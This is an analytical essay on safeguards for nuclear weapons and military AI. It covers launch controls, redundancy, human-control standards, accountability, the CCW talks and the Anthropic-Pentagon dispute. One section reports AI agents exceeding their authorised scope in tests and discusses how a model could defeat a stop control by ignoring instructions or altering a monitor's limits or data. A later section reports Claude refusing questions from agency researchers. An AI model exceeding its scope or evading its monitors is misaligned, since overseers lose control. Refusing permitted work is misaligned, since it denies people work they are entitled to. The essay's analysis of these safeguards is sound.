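Because a single nuclear mistake could be catastrophic, governments use several safeguards at once. Under the two-person rule, nobody may access a nuclear weapon or carry out a critical launch step alone. In an American missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together. Coded locks, known in the United States as permissive action links, prevent a crew or a thief from arming a weapon without a code that someone else controls. Modern American warheads also contain parts that are essential for detonation but fail early in a fire, so an accident should leave the warhead unable to explode.

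A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when the right person orders their use and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim often harm the other. If a missile needs a code from headquarters, an attack that destroys headquarters may also make the missile useless. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, claimed that the Air Force avoided this problem for years by setting the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denied it. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government, much as a drone can be given a planned response to a lost link.

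These safeguards are much better at preventing unauthorised use than at stopping an authorised order based on a false warning. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The officers who receive the order check that it is authentic but do not reassess the warning that led to it.

In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". This does not rule out software that helps produce a warning, so people could still take those actions because of a machine's mistake. The Biden administration had already made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing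 the president's decision as well as executing it.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the White House statement. Donald Trump and Xi have since made broader but vaguer commitments. After their meeting in September 2026, the Chinese government said AI must stay under human control, and the American government announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these measures include no enforcement or verification.

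Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A nuclear strike is clearly a major operation, but a person can be involved in one without controlling the decision to launch it. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

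Before the September meeting, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had proposed more precise limits, described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang wants both countries to rule out AI that independently decides to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such systems. Such attacks are dangerous even if humans control the nuclear decision, because leaders whose command network was disrupted by an AI system might think that a nuclear attack had begun and order a strike themselves. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals.

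### How much does another safeguard add?

Suppose a weapon has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01³). But if 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, such as a loss of power, they fail together about one time in 2,000 (0.05 × 0.01), or about 500 times as often.

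| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with 5% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |

When safeguards share a cause of failure, a second one helps greatly, but a third and a fourth add little. Halving the shared failures to 2.5% would reduce the risk to about one in 4,000, lower than any number of extra safeguards with the same weakness could achieve. A jammer could cut the launcher-hunting drone's recall link and disrupt the satellite navigation that enforces its area limit, but a clock that ends the search would keep working.

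Safeguards on nuclear weapons have also failed from a shared cause. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The break-up set off some of the steps that normally follow a deliberate release, which overcame several of the safeguards on one bomb. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

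### Perrow and Sagan on redundancy

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems. In these systems, parts interact in ways operators do not foresee, and failures spread before anyone can stop them. An extra safeguard adds another part and more possible interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, for instance, builders had added metal plates as a safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

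*The Limits of Safety* (1993), political scientist Scott Sagan's study of the history of American nuclear weapons, describes an extra check that created a new way to get a false warning. In the 1960s the United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the base had survived if contact with it was lost. In January 1968 the bomber crashed close to the base. None of its four bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, it could have destroyed the base too, and commanders in the United States might have mistaken the loss of both for a Soviet attack.

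In a 2004 article, Sagan added that redundancy can change how people behave. A reviewer may check a target less carefully because she knows a colleague will check it too. A commander may also approve attacks closer to houses because the operator can abort them, which offsets the safety the abort control was meant to provide.

Other researchers are more optimistic. Studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control found that organisations could run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents by combining redundancy with constant training and a willingness to report mistakes. The nuclear record does not settle this disagreement, because there has been no accidental nuclear explosion but there have been several close calls. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is also hard to test because it does not predict how often they will happen. Auto GCAS is an added safeguard that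 has saved lives, probably because it does one simple thing and seldom intervenes.

### Stopping a system that does not cooperate

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had acted outside their authorised scope during tests. The agents were not weapons, but the incidents matter for any system that contains similar models. A stop control that works by instructing the model to stop fails if the model doesn't follow the instruction. Whatever leads a model to exceed its authorised scope might also lead it to ignore that instruction, so a single cause could produce both the fault and the failure of the safeguard.

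A stop control should therefore act on something outside the model. On a weapon, a separate circuit could withhold the power needed to arm the warhead. An administrator could cut off planning software's access to other military systems. Runtime assurance is useful here because, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, its guarantee holds whatever the complex controller proposes. But the guarantee would fail if the model could change the limits the monitor enforces or the data the monitor receives. Giving the monitor its own hardware and sensors would reduce that risk.

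Designers could also build a weapon to disarm itself unless a person renews its authorization every ten minutes. This would work even if the communications link failed or the model ignored instructions. However, an enemy could disarm the weapon by jamming the link for ten minutes. That risk may be acceptable for drones searching near a town, but not for a gun that protects a ship from missiles.

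## How much human control is enough, and who answers for errors?

Engineers can give an operator an abort control, but governments have to decide how much human control is enough and who answers for an attack that kills the wrong people. They have argued over two standards for more than a decade. Many states and campaigners want a rule requiring meaningful human control, while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its directive on autonomous weapons.

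### Control and judgment

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. In its version, the technology must be predictable and reliable, the user must have accurate information about the target and its surroundings, people must be able to intervene in time, and someone must answer for the result. Supporters disagree about the details, but most treat the standard as a minimum that the law should enforce. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

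The American standard requires judgement rather than control because, as the white paper of August 2018 explained, an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement if she approves its recommendations by reflex.

This is a fair point, but a person can also exercise judgement without control. A pilot who fires a radar-seeking missile has used judgement but cannot control the missile after launch, when a school bus may drive up to the radar. Requiring only judgement would not address that risk, and people could meet a requirement for control alone by approving attacks by reflex. A draft under discussion in Geneva in March 2026 called for both, in the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control" quoted by Al-Monitor (2026).

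The two standards also differ in who decides how much human control is enough. Pentagon officials decide what is "appropriate" for each American weapon and can revise their decisions as technology and threats change. Supporters of a treaty want states to agree on a limit that no defence ministry can relax by itself. But "meaningful" is vague too, so a government could sign a treaty containing the word and then declare that its launch decisions meet the standard.

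### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make this idea more precise by setting two conditions for it. Their "system" includes the people and organisations involved as well as the machine.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
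- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly blame her for those effects.

Both conditions adapt a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their own actions. Tracking concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different, such as whether the strike would have gone ahead if the truck had carried bread instead of rockets. Tracing can lead back to a much earlier decision. For example, a driver too drunk to steer is still responsible for a crash because she chose to drink before driving.

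Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. If a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles and reliably ignores airliners, it responds to the captain's reasons for using it. A captain who understands the gun and switches it on also satisfies the tracing condition, even though she approves none of its shots.

### An officer with 80 targets

Suppose an officer has 40 minutes to approve a list of 80 targets, or 30 seconds for each. That is slightly longer than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers described for Lavender. The plain approval screen shows her a label and a score but no footage.

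An army could test for tracking with pairs of cases that differ only in one fact that ought to change the decision. For example, men might unload rockets from the truck in one case and bread in the other. If the officer sees only the label "launcher" both times, she will probably approve both strikes. If she approves the lawful strike and rejects the unlawful one in 5 of 20 pairs, the team has responded to that fact in a quarter of them. Other pairs could vary the number of people in the farmhouse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't set a pass mark, so the army would have to decide what share of pairs is enough.

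Tracing can fail even when many people are involved. The officer knows that others may blame her but doesn't know how often the label is wrong. The developers know the error rate on their test images but not how fast the headquarters works. The official who set the limit on civilian deaths may not know how often the program undercounts people. Each understands part of the system, and perhaps nobody understands enough to answer for the strike.

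| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The officer approves 80 labels in 40 minutes | Weak | Weak, because nobody knows enough |
| The same, but a commander who knows the tested error rates sets the pace | Weak | Satisfied by the commander |
| A trained officer who knows the error rates studies footage for ten minutes per target | Stronger | Satisfied by the officer |
| A captain switches on a well-tested gun against missiles | Strong for that task | Satisfied by the captain |

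Making a commander sign for the list is not enough, because in the second row the commander answers for the mistakes but none of them are prevented.

A system could respond perfectly to a commander's reasons and still kill far too many civilians, if the commander thinks 20 civilian deaths are acceptable to kill one junior fighter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to track the *relevant* moral reasons, but people have to decide which reasons are relevant before anyone can test whether a system tracks them.

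### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, who later wrote about minotaurs with Henschke, argued that nobody could fairly take the blame if a truly autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He then rules out three candidates:

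1. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they cannot predict everything that a machine will do once it learns from experience.
2. The commander did not choose the target and could not control the choice.
3. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing.

He concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

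The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame will fall on someone who could not have prevented the accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, so operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Many people then blamed the operators.

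An operator can be partly at fault even when her employer has given her a job that people do badly, such as monitoring an automated system. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software repeatedly misclassified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Investigators also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

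The officer with 80 targets could also become a crumple zone, like the people Green warned about who oversee government algorithms. Before blaming her, an inquiry would have to establish what she could see, how long she had, and what would have happened to her if she had rejected half the list.

### What can a commander answer for?

Defenders of autonomous weapons usually reply to Sparrow that the commander is responsible, as she is for artillery. Suppose that in realistic tests a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in 200 attacks, and that a commander orders 400 attacks a month near a town. She can't predict which attacks will go wrong, but she should expect about two mistakes a month, and she can fairly be held responsible for accepting them. If the drone's error rate in use turns out to be one in 20, the people who tested and approved it may be more responsible than she is.

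This reply deals with much of Sparrow's argument, but it doesn't cover a rare error by a weapon that everyone tested, approved and used carefully. A missile with a broken fin can also kill the wrong people without anyone being at fault, and few people think this makes missiles unethical. It seems too much to demand that someone be to blame for every wrongful death, and more reasonable to demand that someone answer for the decision to use the weapon in that place, knowing what tests had shown.

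The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower than the moral argument. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, but under the court's statute, commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control. This applies if they knew, or were at fault for not knowing, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in their power. A drone has no intentions and so can't commit a crime, which means prosecutors would usually have to charge the commander over her own decision. Most war crimes require intent or something close to it, so carelessness is not normally enough.

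The same problem arises without autonomous weapons. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital. People had controlled every step, so more human control would make such mistakes less likely only if it gave people better information. It would not by itself make anyone criminally liable.

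A state can still compensate people harmed by its forces without finding any individual guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Compensation helps families, but it gives a careless commander little reason to change unless her superiors also hold her accountable.

### Two more years in Geneva

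States have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2023, an expert group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA, 2025). The group agreed on those elements on 4 September 2026.

The fullest account of these elements is in a Japanese article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The elements call for a responsible human chain of command, measures against automation bias, a way to stop the weapon where feasible, and suitable limits on targets, duration and area. People cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. That principle rules out the machine as one of Sparrow's three candidates, but it doesn't settle which of the other two is responsible.

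The group defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target and cause death "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the definition covers any "combination" of weapons and components "operating together". Read literally, it might include a sensor or analysis program that is merely able to feed a target to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to review that program's legality. But the definition may exclude the whole arrangement if an officer approves each strike, even after only half a minute.

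The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what to do with the elements. It ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise.

| Proposal | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
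| Adopted | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The mandate is a step forward because the group now has to write the instrument, whereas previously it had to collect elements for one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said they settled on "develop", according to a Yeni Şafak report citing Swiss radio and television. The Associated Press gives the English verb as "elaborate" (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In 2028 the group will recommend whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol, but it must agree by consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 parties can block the recommendation.

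Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a new protocol, arguing that states should settle their remaining differences in negotiations instead of repeating the discussion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews.

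The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relays a report by The Guardian in which diplomats said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a text that everyone could accept. These diplomats were on the other side of the argument, and the final document does not name the states that objected.

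The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the expert group's result a missed opportunity because, in its view, the group mostly restated general principles of the law of war and could not agree on what to prohibit. The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and restricting the others. Its criticism seems right, because commanders already have to protect civilians, whereas a ban on weapons that target people would settle in advance a question that each commander now has to answer.

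Counts of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN committee to call for negotiations on an instrument. Five voted against (the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus) and nine abstained, including China. A state could vote for that resolution and still prefer a non-binding text. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

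Those states could write a treaty outside the CCW, where its opponents could not block it, as others did for cluster munitions in 2008. It would bind only the states that joined, which probably would not include the United States or Russia. A non-binding text might include both but would give neither a legal duty. States can also leave a treaty. Al-Monitor notes that European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. A treaty could still restrain some armies, which would benefit people in the wars those armies fight, and make other states' weapons harder to export. The expert group next meets on 1 March 2027.

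### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its Claude models by contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had asked for two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote the company as saying that such surveillance would violate fundamental rights and that today's models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons could therefore disappear if the models improved.

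On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March under two laws. It bars the company's products from the supply chain for Pentagon contracts, so the effects go well beyond the loss of one customer.

The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a tool whose maker forbids military work. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms exclude battlefield management and weapons development, which are routine work for defence contractors. Freedom Bunker's blog post *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. His list is longer than Anthropic's two exceptions and is hard to reconcile with Claude's reported role in suggesting targets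 during the war with Iran. He may have been describing the company's standard terms rather than those it offered the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the designation under one of the laws. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found it to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation.

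The rulings conflict less than they seem to because they apply different laws. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the law in the California case requires a bad motive, and the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had none. The majority held that the law in the appeals case requires only a reasonable belief that there is a risk, while the dissenting judge thought it requires malice too. The courts did disagree about free speech, as the appeals court rejected the retaliation claim.

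The appeals court gave weight to two incidents that Steptoe describes. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version after deployment. The court thought it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. By that reasoning, almost any supplier of AI models could be a risk, so the designation must rest mainly on the refusals and the dispute over terms.

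On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays from Reuters its argument that the majority had read a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could cover any contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided by early December, so the designation remains in force.

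### Are contract terms a legitimate check?

A company may decline to sell a model for a particular use, and an army may decline to buy it on those terms. If the contract states the limit, the army knows about it before anyone depends on the model. The company may also know more than the army about how the model fails, so a refusal on grounds of reliability is useful evidence. The army can test the claim and, if the model passes, ask the company to remove the limit.

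The main objection is that voters can't remove a company's directors as they can a government that uses force badly, and those directors may drop a restriction when they need the money. A supplier also can't easily tell whether an army is complying with a restriction inside classified systems.

A single company's refusal may have little effect. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use AI in its classified systems. If one of nine suppliers refuses to support fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can ask the other eight. The refusal stops the project only if the other eight also refuse or their models aren't good enough.

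When the limit takes effect also matters. An army can plan around a use that the contract excludes from the start, but people may die if a model unexpectedly stops answering while missiles are approaching. The Pentagon's concern about refusals is strongest in the second case, although a model can refuse unpredictably whatever its supplier's contract says. Testing and a simpler backup would address that fault in any company's model.

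Even if the Pentagon was right to reject Anthropic's terms, that alone didn't justify blacklisting the company. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that Hegseth announced the decision first and found reasons afterwards. They warn that companies will stop adopting safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any it dislikes. The officials were arguing for a rehearing, just as a Trump-aligned think tank argued against one, but their concern is reasonable because a supplier that fears a blacklist has less reason to admit that its model is unreliable.

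The Pentagon's offer to stay within "all lawful uses" would reassure people more if the law covered autonomous weapons more fully. States have left the weapons' legal status open in Geneva for at least two years, and no American statute seems to prohibit them outright. Congress could turn Anthropic's reliability condition into law by requiring any AI model to pass set tests before it controls a weapon without human approval. The rule would apply to xAI and Google as well, and the Pentagon could meet it by showing cleared legislators the results.
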